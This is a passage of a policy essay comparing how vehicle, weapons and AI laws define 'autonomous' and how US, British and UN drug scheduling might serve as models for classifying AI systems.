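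A weakness of the levels as law is that they depend on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020, Tesla described its software for city streets as level 2, which kept it outside the state's testing rules. The description was defensible because Tesla told drivers to keep watching. But this lets a company choose its legal category by deciding what to ask of the driver, regardless of how well the software drives.

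### A test that officials apply

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" instead of SAE's levels. A vehicle passes if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Secretary of State, a government minister, applies the test for particular places and conditions, so a car could pass on motorways but fail in towns.

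A manufacturer therefore has to show what the car can do as well as what the manufacturer intended. The act also makes clear that a value judgment is involved, because it defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe standard". According to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024), ministers must set out safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. A car that was safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful and competent one might save lives overall and still not meet the standard.

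The act bases the boundary on monitoring because it uses the boundary to decide who is to blame. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who could take control but isn't doing so, and who commits no offence if the car drives badly. It would be unfair to excuse somebody whose job was to watch the road, or to prosecute somebody whom the manufacturer had told to relax. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* explains that the act treats vehicles with no user-in-charge separately. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole scheme working by the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet about how accurately officials apply the test.

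### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

California's DMV had to answer a different question, whether Tesla had misled its customers. Tesla had sold driver assistance under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", although drivers had to supervise both. Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in Oakland in July 2025 (Hot Air, 2025). An administrative law judge hears disputes for government agencies and, in a case like this one, proposes a decision that the agency can adopt or change.

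Cox asked what a reasonable customer would take the names to mean and concluded that Tesla had broken state law. Electrek (2026) quotes the ruling as calling the name "Autopilot" part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about one name since 2014 and the other since 2016.

The judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). However, it put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Electrek puts that period at 60 days and AP's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) at 90. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot"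 in its California marketing and had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". According to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the department announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend the company's licences.

No technical standard could have decided this case. An engineer might defend the name as accurate because an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot, but many buyers could still have believed that the car needed no supervision. A judge who hears evidence about both the technology and the advertising is well placed to settle such a dispute. However, the ruling came eleven years after Tesla started using the name, and customers relied on the name in the meantime.

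Under the UK act, companies may use certain designated terms only for authorised vehicles, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A company can check the list before it advertises, which is much more predictable than waiting for a judge to rule. But it can also invent a word that isn't on the list, so a general ban on misleading customers remains useful.

### The Pentagon's definition

The US Defense Department wrote its own definition in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot fired it at is semi-autonomous, while one that loiters over an area and attacks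 any radar it finds is autonomous.

Under the directive, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can interrupt it. The directive classes it as "operator-supervised" if the operator can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some supervised systems are exempt, including those that fire at equipment rather than people to defend a staffed base against sudden attacks.

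The department therefore uses the category internally to pick out the weapons that need more scrutiny. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

One department writes, revises and applies this definition, so revision can be fast. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The government had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency that relays the Washington Post.

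The revision also matters to AI companies. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's favour by refusing to drop its ban on fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI reached an agreement instead. The alleged wording of that agreement, given by Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, bars using OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If that wording is accurate, the Pentagon can loosen part of its supplier's restriction by rewriting its own policy.

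### One definition for 128 states

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) reported that the definition was still the main subject of debate at the August 2024 session.

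By December 2025 the expert group had a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The revised version, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, covers weapons and components "operating together" that can take the same three steps with deadly results and without a human operator intervening.

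The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may be larger than it looks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new one. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several guns may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, states could have to legally review equipment that is not usually considered a weapon. The group's chair, however, thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

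The chair also stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. The group had considered wordings based on purpose and rejected them. A weapon still meets the definition if people choose a category of targets, such as tanks, because the machine decides which tank to attack. The chair contrasted this with attackers choosing a specific group themselves, such as a particular formation.

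SAE's levels depend on the manufacturer's intention, the UN text depends on capability, and the British test requires both. A definition based on capability is harder to evade, since a government can't exempt a weapon by describing it differently. It is also harder to check, because military secrecy keeps outsiders from inspecting the weapon and a software update can change what it can do.

### Why states want different words

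A treaty can ban or restrict only what its definition covers, so states argue over the definition with the restrictions in mind. In a 2018 working paper, China proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons by five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government that accepted this definition could support a ban and still develop nearly everything it had planned.

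Organisations that want strict rules need a wide definition for the same reason. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) told the expert group in August that every later provision depends on the definition and that states must not narrow it.

The United States only partly fits this pattern, because its own directive defines autonomous weapons broadly. But the American definition triggers only an internal review, and Washington opposes new binding rules. A wide definition is less of a threat to the United States if the attached duties are weak, and it has concentrated on those duties. At the March 2026 session, its delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella. Good faith is harder for an outsider to test than control, because any army can claim it.

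In September, the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed from the same report that contained the agreed definition. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to ethics, predictability, reliability and the design of weapons among the removals. Consensus gives every state a veto, but some states lack the staff to use it well. Tan relays that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to the final day, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that small delegations could not keep up with the edits.

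The definition was also easier to agree on because it binds nobody. Türkiye, a large exporter of armed drones, put on record that it understood the definition as "descriptive" and without prejudice to later views. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

The parties met again in November 2026 to decide the text's future. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". On the last morning, delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions". According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate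 on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an "instrument", and states will then decide whether it is binding.

An advantage of consensus is that no state can complain that others imposed the definition on it. But after more than ten years, it has produced a working definition with no legal force, and the states most likely to build the weapons can still stop that definition from becoming binding.

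### Software with "varying levels of autonomy"

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't provide a scale of levels like SAE's. In its February 2025 guidelines on the definition, the European Commission said a system needs only some independence from human involvement to meet this part of the definition. This excludes only systems designed to work solely with full manual control. A program that produces a recommendation nobody had spelled out has enough autonomy, even if an employee types in the applicant's details by hand.

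Almost any useful software passes that test, so the word does little to distinguish AI from other software. The guidelines link autonomy to inference, and it is mostly inference that determines which systems count as AI. For example, a program that forecasts tomorrow's sales by repeating last year's average falls outside the definition, even though it calculates without human intervention.

A low bar makes sense here because the act attaches few duties to being an AI system. Its heavier duties depend on the use, such as hiring or credit scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must ensure that a person can interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar. The UN draft of December 2025 similarly listed timely deactivation as a safeguard for autonomous weapons. In both texts, the duty to make a machine stoppable follows from its classification, so being stoppable doesn't exempt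 the machine from that classification.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a finer scale, with five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the first level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the fourth, the agent works alone but asks the user to approve important steps, and at the fifth, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

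"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A programmer can move a coding agent from the fourth level, where the user is an approver, to the fifth, where the user is an observer, by turning off its requests for permission, without changing the model. The levels would therefore be hard to use in a law that regulates models, but they could be used in one that regulates products. They also describe how a user is supposed to behave, so somebody who approves 200 requests a day without reading them still counts as an approver, despite acting as an observer.

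Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary either. An earlier scale, in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), also has a "consultant" level, but there the AI is the consultant and the human takes the lead.

### A guard with a stop button

An invented example shows how far the definitions differ. An armed vehicle guards a military airfield, driving itself round the perimeter, partly on a public road. Its makers designed it to stop safely without help if something fails. It identifies hostile drones and helicopters and shoots them down without human approval. A guard watches on a screen and can stop the driving or the shooting with a button. The vehicle can't change its own mission.

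| Definition | Is the vehicle autonomous? | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 driving levels | Level 4 | Its design does not rely on the guard to drive safely |
| UK self-driving test | It may pass, but it is not travelling autonomously while the guard watches | Somebody is monitoring it in order to step in |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, "operator-supervised" | It selects and attacks targets without further input |
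| UN text of September 2026 | Yes | It is capable of killing without an operator's intervention |
| China's 2018 proposal | No | The guard can stop it |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No | It can't change its own goals or domain |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the act exempts purely military systems | It infers what to do from its sensors |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | Level 5 | The guard can only watch or stop it |

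The definitions differ because they serve different purposes, not because anyone in this example disputes a fact about the vehicle. British ministers need to know whom to blame if the vehicle runs a red light, and a person who is watching in order to intervene could plausibly be blamed. The Pentagon wants to know whether the weapon needs extra scrutiny before anyone uses it, and a stop button doesn't prove that the software recognises the right helicopter.

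The factual question that matters is whether the guard can press the button in time. If the vehicle detects a drone 400 metres away flying at 40 metres a second, the drone will arrive in ten seconds. If the gun fires two seconds after detection, the guard has only those two seconds to notice a mistake and stop the first shot. Testers could measure how often guards manage it. China's wording depends on whether there is a way to stop the weapon, however late the guard reacts. The American directive is better on this point because its test is whether the operator can step in before the damage is unacceptable, though somebody must still decide how much damage is unacceptable.

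### Shared facts, separate thresholds

A single definition of "autonomous" would prevent some disputes. An engineer who follows ISO's vocabulary would say that the patrol vehicle is not autonomous, while a lawyer at the Pentagon would say that it is. If a contract between them banned "autonomous weapons" without defining the term, both could sign in good faith and later end up in court.

But any one definition would fit most of the other laws badly, because the laws impose different duties and the consequences of including or missing a case differ. If the EU adopted the boundary between levels 2 and 3, the AI Act would not cover a hiring tool whenever the employer had to supervise its recommendations, even if the tool was biased and the supervisor trusted it. If the Pentagon adopted the EU's low threshold, a missile that used image recognition to follow a target chosen by a pilot would need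 the same senior approval as one that chose the target itself.

Agreeing on the facts an adjudicator should establish would be more useful. These include who monitors the system, who chooses its goal or target, how long it acts before anyone checks, and whether a person can stop it in time. Engineers could write that list and improve it as they learn more. Each legislature could then decide which answers trigger the duties it imposes. J3016 already works roughly like this for cars, since SAE described the levels of automation and the states decided to regulate from level 3 up.

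Someone independent would need to check the facts, because a manufacturer reporting its own answers can pick convenient ones. Courts would also keep a role. With such a list, the judge in the Tesla case could have established more quickly what the software did and what drivers had to do, but would still have had to decide what buyers thought "Autopilot" meant.

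## Drug scheduling

American drug law has separated fact-finding from decision-making since the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, under which one department assesses what a drug does and another decides how strictly to control it. Britain and the United Nations divide the work differently. Chemists keep inventing drugs to escape all three systems, so drug scheduling also shows how definitions hold up when people try to evade them. The parallels with AI are the author's own unless credited to someone else.

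### Two departments and five lists

Scheduling places a drug on one of five lists, which determine how strictly the government controls it. Schedule I is the strictest and includes heroin, while Schedule V includes some cough syrups. To put a drug in Schedule I, the Attorney General must find that it has a high potential for abuse, no "currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States", and no accepted safety for use under medical supervision. Drugs in the other schedules have an accepted medical use, and the controls loosen as the risk of abuse and dependence falls. The Attorney General normally delegates these decisions to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency within the Justice Department.

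Before DEA can propose a change, it must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific evaluation and a recommended schedule. The act lists eight factors to weigh. According to the U.S. Code (2010), HHS considers five in full: the drug's pharmacological effect, the state of scientific knowledge, the risk to public health, the risk of dependence, and whether the substance is an immediate precursor of a controlled one. HHS considers only the scientific and medical aspects of the other three, which are the potential for abuse, the history and pattern of abuse, and the scope and significance of abuse. The act requires HHS to reply only "within a reasonable time".

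DEA then publishes a proposed rule and offers a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends an outcome. The head of DEA issues the final rule, and people it affects can challenge it in court.

Congress argued over this division in 1970. The Senate's bill left scheduling to the Attorney General, who only had to get the health department's "advice". Doctors, scientists and health officials told the House that the questions were largely medical, and the House gave the health department more power. The department's recommendations now bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters, and if it recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the Attorney General cannot control it. This history appears in the Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), an opinion from the office that interprets the law for the executive branch.

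The opinion also explains which HHS determinations bind DEA, and when. Suppose HHS finds that a drug relieves nausea and concludes that it has an accepted medical use. DEA must accept the finding about nausea while it decides whether to start a formal rulemaking. It need not accept the conclusion, because whether the finding amounts to an accepted medical use is partly a legal question. Once the rulemaking starts, the finding is no longer binding either, but DEA must still give it "significant deference" and can't reassess the science from scratch.

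Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026) describes a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that DEA had followed HHS's recommendation in all 84 of the cases reviewed that had reached a final decision. Two departments can evidently share this job without constant conflict, but the figure does not show that their decisions were right, since DEA may have repeated HHS's mistakes. GAO also found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of HHS that does the evaluations, had never written down what "potential for abuse" means. Its scientists rely on professional judgment, which they admitted is difficult when a substance resembles nothing already scheduled. DEA waited three years for a recommendation on one such substance, xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers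 mix into street drugs.

In an AI version of this system, the federal testing centre CAISI could determine what a model can do, and the Commerce Department could decide whether those abilities put it in a regulated category. The department would have to accept CAISI's test results, but not its opinion on the category. If Congress copied the 1970 act closely, CAISI could also veto the regulation of a model that it considered harmless. But it could not make Commerce regulate a dangerous model, just as HHS cannot make DEA control a drug.

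The parallel is weakest when applying the list to a particular case. A molecule is fixed, so a laboratory can identify the drug in a seized powder, and a second laboratory will normally agree. The hard part of drug law is deciding what belongs on the list, but with AI it is also hard to decide whether a particular model fits the definition. A developer can alter a model overnight, and in the British hacking exercise the models' apparent ability depended on how long the testers let them run. A binding finding about a model would therefore have to specify the version, the test and how long the model was allowed to run, and it should lapse when the developer changes the model substantially.

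### What "accepted" measures

The closest parallel to a dispute over how to define "frontier" or "general-purpose" AI is the long dispute over whether marijuana has a "currently accepted medical use". Congress did not define that phrase, a great deal depends on it, and two federal departments have given it different meanings.

Congress placed marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. Reformers petitioned in 1972 to move it to another schedule. The government refused three times, and each time a federal appeals court sent the case back. In 1988 DEA's own administrative law judge recommended Schedule II, but the head of the agency rejected the recommendation the next year. DEA applied an eight-part test that included whether the drug was generally available and whether a substantial segment of American doctors recognised its use. In 1991 the court sent this refusal back too, because a Schedule I drug,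 which doctors may not prescribe, could not logically meet those criteria.

An AI law could create the same problem if it defined "frontier" models as those that regulators did not yet understand, and also kept outsiders from accessing them. Few people could then gain the experience needed to remove a model from the category.

DEA adopted a five-part test in 1992. A drug that FDA has not approved has an accepted medical use only if:

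- its chemistry is known and reproducible
- there are adequate safety studies
- adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works
- qualified experts accept it
- the scientific evidence is widely available

The court upheld this version in 1994, 22 years after the original petition. The DEA later denied several more petitions under the same test.

In October 2022 President Biden asked for a new review. HHS agreed that a drug passing the five-part test had an accepted medical use, but thought there should be another way to qualify, so it devised a two-part test. The first part requires licensed practitioners to have widespread experience of using the drug under state programmes, for a use that medical regulators recognise. The second requires "some credible scientific support" for at least one of those uses. Marijuana passed the first part because more than 30,000 practitioners in 43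 jurisdictions could recommend it, and over six million patients had registered. It passed the second based on studies of pain, nausea and loss of appetite, although no professional medical organisation recommended it.

DEA's test measures the strength of the evidence that a drug works, while HHS's test mainly measures what doctors and their regulators do and accepts weaker evidence. Someone who agreed with every clinical study could therefore still side with either DEA or HHS.

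In a 2024 opinion, the Justice Department sided with HHS and called DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow". Dictionaries from when the drug act was passed defined "accepted" as widely used or generally approved, so the practice of ordinary doctors had to count. FDA can also refuse approval for reasons unrelated to medical use, such as missing patent information. Congress named the FDA's statute elsewhere in the act, but not in this phrase. DEA objected that the new test gave too much weight to state decisions. The department conceded some tension with the rulings of 1991 and 1994, but noted that the petitioners then had only anecdotes about doctors' views, and that no state had a medical programme on the present scale.

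The opinion's reading of the word "accepted" is persuasive. Kreit (2026), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, adds two overlooked pieces of legislative history that count against DEA's definition. How the government arrived at the new test is harder to defend. Mikos (2024), in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, notes that HHS introduced it only after the president had asked for a review, and that DEA accepted it after urging from the Justice Department's lawyers. The Attorney General signed the proposal that followed, although DEA's administrator usually signs such notices, as *reading tea leaves on marijuana* (2024) observed. According to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), FDA later told GAO's auditors that nobody had meant the two-part test to be the standard.

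A test that officials write while considering one case will look designed for that case, even if it is a good test. An agency that wrote its first capability test for AI after the White House had taken a view on a particular model would face the same suspicion. It could also confuse evidence about the model with evidence about its use. The EU's criteria for designating a model include both kinds, since benchmark scores measure the model and the number of business users measures its use. The European Commission can weigh both, but a law that used a single word such as "advanced" would leave agencies to argue over which kind of evidence should decide.

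### Marijuana in late 2026

The Justice Department proposed in May 2024 to move all marijuana to Schedule III. A hearing planned for January 2025 never took place. In April 2026, following an order from President Trump, the DEA cancelled the old proceedings and started new ones (DEA, 2026).

On 23 April the government also moved some marijuana to Schedule III with immediate effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), the change covers marijuana under a state medical licence and any FDA-approved product that contains marijuana. Other marijuana stays in Schedule I. The acting Attorney General used a power to schedule drugs, where treaties require it, without the usual findings or procedure. Licensed businesses gained tax deductions that the law denies to sellers of Schedule I drugs.

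The same flower can therefore be in either schedule, depending on who holds it and under what licence. AI laws could do something similar, with light duties for a model that only vetted laboratories can use and heavier ones once anyone can download it. This would address the objection that compute thresholds ignore how developers distribute their models. However, inspectors would need a different way to detect diversion. They can weigh what remains of a licensed crop, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

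The new hearing on the rest of the drug began in June, and DEA's docket lists eleven days of transcripts. DEA refused to admit some supporters of reform, including the legalisation group NORML, according to NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026). The judge, Derek Julius, paused the case on 29 September to consider whether to admit GAO's report as evidence. Opponents of the change had requested the pause, although the report made no finding about cannabis, as Hasse noted in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026). By 9 November, the parties had filed their final briefs, but the judge had not yet issued a recommendation.

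The partial order was also in court. In September, the D.C. Circuit refused to halt it (Law360, *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling*). DEA began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries in late October (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). On 25 November, a federal appeals court stopped DEA from enforcing new restrictions on companies seeking its approval (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*).

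More than four years after Biden's request, nobody had definitively settled what "currently accepted medical use" means. The court that upheld DEA's test in 1994 asked only whether the test was reasonable, but since *Loper Bright* a court would have to decide for itself which reading of the phrase is better.

### New drugs made to escape the list

When the law lists controlled drugs by name, chemists have a reason to make slightly different drugs that are not on the list. The United States has tried three responses, which differ in who decides whether to control a new substance and when.

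The first is temporary scheduling, which since 1984 has let the Attorney General put a substance in Schedule I without the usual findings to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The power applies only if no schedule already lists the substance and FDA has neither approved nor exempted it, as DEA (2017) explained in a notice on fentanyl. DEA gives 30 days' notice and considers three of the eight factors, all concerning actual abuse and public health. The order lasts two years, and DEA can extend it for a third if it has begun permanent scheduling. Courts cannot review the order itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*.

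The time limits worked badly for variants of fentanyl, a very strong opioid. The DEA issued a temporary order in February 2018 that should have lasted two years, but Congress repeatedly extended it until July 2025. An expiry date puts pressure on officials to finish the permanent process, but legislators who fear the consequences of a lapse can postpone the date.

An AI law could let a regulator restrict a model for 90 days after someone discovers a serious danger, while the regulator gathers evidence for a lasting decision. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 was as fast as a temporary drug order, but it had no published finding of danger and no fixed end date. A developer may be able to fix a model's safeguards within days, which has no equivalent for a drug like heroin, so an AI order should end early if the developer shows that the danger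 has gone. Until then, the order should also cover later versions, so that the developer can't avoid it by releasing the same model under a new version number.

The second answer is to compare a new substance with drugs already listed. The Analogue Act of 1986 treats a substance meant for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts also require that the substance have a similar effect on the body, or that the seller claim or intend one. No official has to list the substance first. A jury decides after the sale whether it was similar enough, usually with chemists testifying on both sides.

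Chemists have no agreed measure of "substantial" similarity. Two molecules can differ by a single atom and have very different effects. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the act too vague to apply to one stimulant, alphaethyltryptamine, after experts disagreed about whether it resembled two scheduled hallucinogens. Most later vagueness challenges failed, but even a careful seller still cannot look up whether a compound is similar enough to a scheduled drug to be covered.

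In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reduced the risk of convicting people who could not have known that what they sold was illegal. Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants known as "bath salts". The Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what it was, or that the seller knew the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing the law. The ruling did not change the test of similarity.

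An AI equivalent would cover any model substantially similar to one a regulator had already designated. Van Arsdale and Frazier suggest a related precedent, the FDA's approval of generic drugs, in which a manufacturer can avoid a full review by showing that its product is close enough to an approved one. They see parallels with defining frontier AI by comparing models with one another.

But structure is a poor guide to what a model can do. A small student model may share few parameters with its teacher and still reproduce much of its ability, and a few hours of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while leaving nearly all of its weights almost unchanged. Regulators would therefore have to compare AI models mainly by their abilities. The knowledge requirement from *McFadden* would also cause trouble, because a developer could avoid learning that its model was similar by never testing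 it. That requirement suits a criminal law that can send people to prison, but a law on safety reports would do better to require the test.

The third answer is to define a whole class of substances by structure. DEA's 2018 order covered any substance that differed from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways, such as having one ring of atoms replaced with another. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) examines this approach. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026), the class could contain up to 24 million chemicals, too many to evaluate one by one. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 permanently placed the class in Schedule I.

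A chemist can check a molecule against the five changes on paper before making it, so the definition is much more predictable than the Analogue Act's. It is also over-inclusive, because federal scientists tested some members of the class and found that most acted as opioids but a few had little or no such effect. Critics of the HALT Act objected that it had no quick way to release from control a substance that was harmless or might prove useful as a medicine. The act set up an easier route for researchers, but Representative Steve Cohen wrote to DEA after December 2025 that the regulations to implement the act were still outstanding.

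| | Temporary order | Analogue test | Class definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides about a new substance | DEA, after it appears | A jury, after a sale | The legislature, before anyone makes it |
| Can a seller know in advance? | Only once DEA gives notice | Often not | Yes, from the structure |
| Main weakness | Temporary controls tend to last | Experts disagree about similarity | Covers harmless substances |
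| AI equivalent | Short restriction on a named model | "Similar to a designated model" | All models derived from a designated one |
| Where the parallel fails | A developer can repair a model | Similar weights can behave differently | Design says little about ability |

A compute threshold is already a class definition in a sense, since it depends on how a model was made and not on what it does. A class based on a model's design would be useless, because nearly all large language models share the same basic design. A class based on ancestry is more promising. A law could cover every model made by modifying a designated model's weights, which would include copies with their safeguards removed. It would also include harmless descendants, such as a version cut down to translate menus, so the law would need a quick way to remove harmless members from the class, which the HALT Act lacks.

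Congress can also schedule a drug itself. The Congressional Research Service points out that this may be quicker than a rulemaking that takes months or years, and that Congress does not have to make the findings that DEA must. Legislators bypass the medical evaluation when it is slow and the danger is plain, which is odd in a system designed to leave medical judgments to medical experts.

### Britain's advisers and its catch-all

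Britain sorts drugs into classes A, B and C under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change the list, but they don't have to take its advice. The council can therefore delay a decision and make it embarrassing for ministers, but it has less power than HHS.

In January 2009 the government moved cannabis from class C to the stricter class B against the council's recommendation. The council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, argued in a lecture published that October that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, including cannabis and ecstasy. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed Nutt, saying that a government adviser could not also campaign against government policy. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

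Johnson was entitled to consider things that Nutt had not, such as the message that a weaker classification might send. But ministers had presented the classes as a ranking of harm, and the council knew more about harm. A government that wants to rank drugs by harm and also use the ranking to send messages will eventually quarrel with its scientists. Ministers could have the same quarrel with an AI panel if they kept a popular domestic model out of a "high-risk" category for economic reasons but called the classification scientific. They could avoid this by publishing the panel's finding separately from their own reasons.

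The government rejected the council's advice again after Nutt left. In March 2023 the council advised against controlling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, under the 1971 act. It acknowledged that heavy use can damage nerves but thought the penalties would be out of proportion to the harm. The government made the gas a class C drug that November.

Selling nitrous oxide for recreation was already illegal under the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which defines banned substances by their effect rather than by the usual method of listing them. The act bans the supply of any substance capable of affecting a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. A chemist therefore can't avoid the ban by slightly altering a molecule if the new one still has such an effect. The act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, along with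 drugs that the 1971 act already controls. Possession for personal use is generally not an offence.

The catch-all largely achieved its most visible aim of stopping shops from selling "legal highs". By 2018 more than 300 had closed or stopped selling them, though some of the trade moved to street dealers. The definition was harder to apply. The advisory council had warned in 2015 that the surest evidence of a psychoactive effect comes from people who have taken the substance, and a laboratory cannot ethically give unknown drugs to volunteers for each prosecution. Forensic scientists mostly use a proxy instead, testing whether a substance acts on the relevant receptors in cells. In 2016 the council also advised that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that widen the blood vessels, fell outside the act because they affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later, in a case about nitrous oxide, the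 Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect was enough.

An AI catch-all might cover every system capable of helping somebody cause mass harm, apart from a list of exemptions. Like the 2016 act, it would define its scope by effect, so it would cover a dangerous model however little compute the developer had used. But a drug that has no effect at an ordinary dose will usually still have none a year later, while testers may find a new ability in an old model by giving it better tools or more time. A developer could therefore release a model that nobody thought capable of such help and later learn that the law had covered it from the start. To prevent this, the law would need to specify a standard test and excuse developers whose models had passed it on release. Unless the law also set a minimum level of help, the legislature would have to exempt most of the internet, since even a search engine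 can help a terrorist a little.

### Experts propose and states vote

UN treaties from 1961 and 1971 oblige most countries to control listed drugs. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews a substance and recommends how to schedule it. The 53 states on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote. Under the 1971 treaty, the WHO's assessment is "determinative" on medical and scientific matters, but the states may also weigh economic, social and legal factors. This resembles the American division of authority, except that governments fill the DEA's role.

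The 1961 treaty put cannabis in two of its schedules, including Schedule IV, which it reserves for especially harmful drugs with little medical value. (The UN numbers its schedules differently from the United States.) In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV but keeping it under the treaty's ordinary controls. States postponed the decision several times, then approved the change on 2 December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. If one supporter had voted against it, the vote would have tied and cannabis would have stayed in Schedule IV. The commission did not adopt the WHO's other recommendations on cannabis.

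The close vote mostly reflected disagreements about policy, not chemistry. Some of the states that voted against the change feared it would suggest that cannabis was safe, and others wanted to avoid encouraging legalisation elsewhere. A better review by the WHO's committee could not have resolved those disagreements, and the treaty rightly leaves them to governments.

Even so, the commission reached a decision that nearly half its members opposed. The talks on autonomous weapons, where any state can block a text, have produced only a non-binding definition. An AI treaty could follow the drug model, with the UN's scientific panel recommending dangerous abilities for a common list and states adopting each one by majority vote. The governments with the leading developers might refuse to join because they could be outvoted. A drug treaty can survive a few reluctant members because most countries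 have users, dealers and laboratories, but a treaty on frontier models would cover very few such models without the United States and China.

The WHO's reviewers also have an advantage that an AI panel would lack. Scientists anywhere can study a sample of cannabis and publish the results, and the plant will have changed little when the states vote two years later. A few companies own the most capable AI models and decide who may test them, and those models would probably be replaced before a vote.

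## Chemical scheduling

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons through a general definition, so it largely avoids the trouble that drug laws have with new, unlisted substances. It uses lists mainly to decide what its 193 member states must report and open to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections.

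### One ban and three lists

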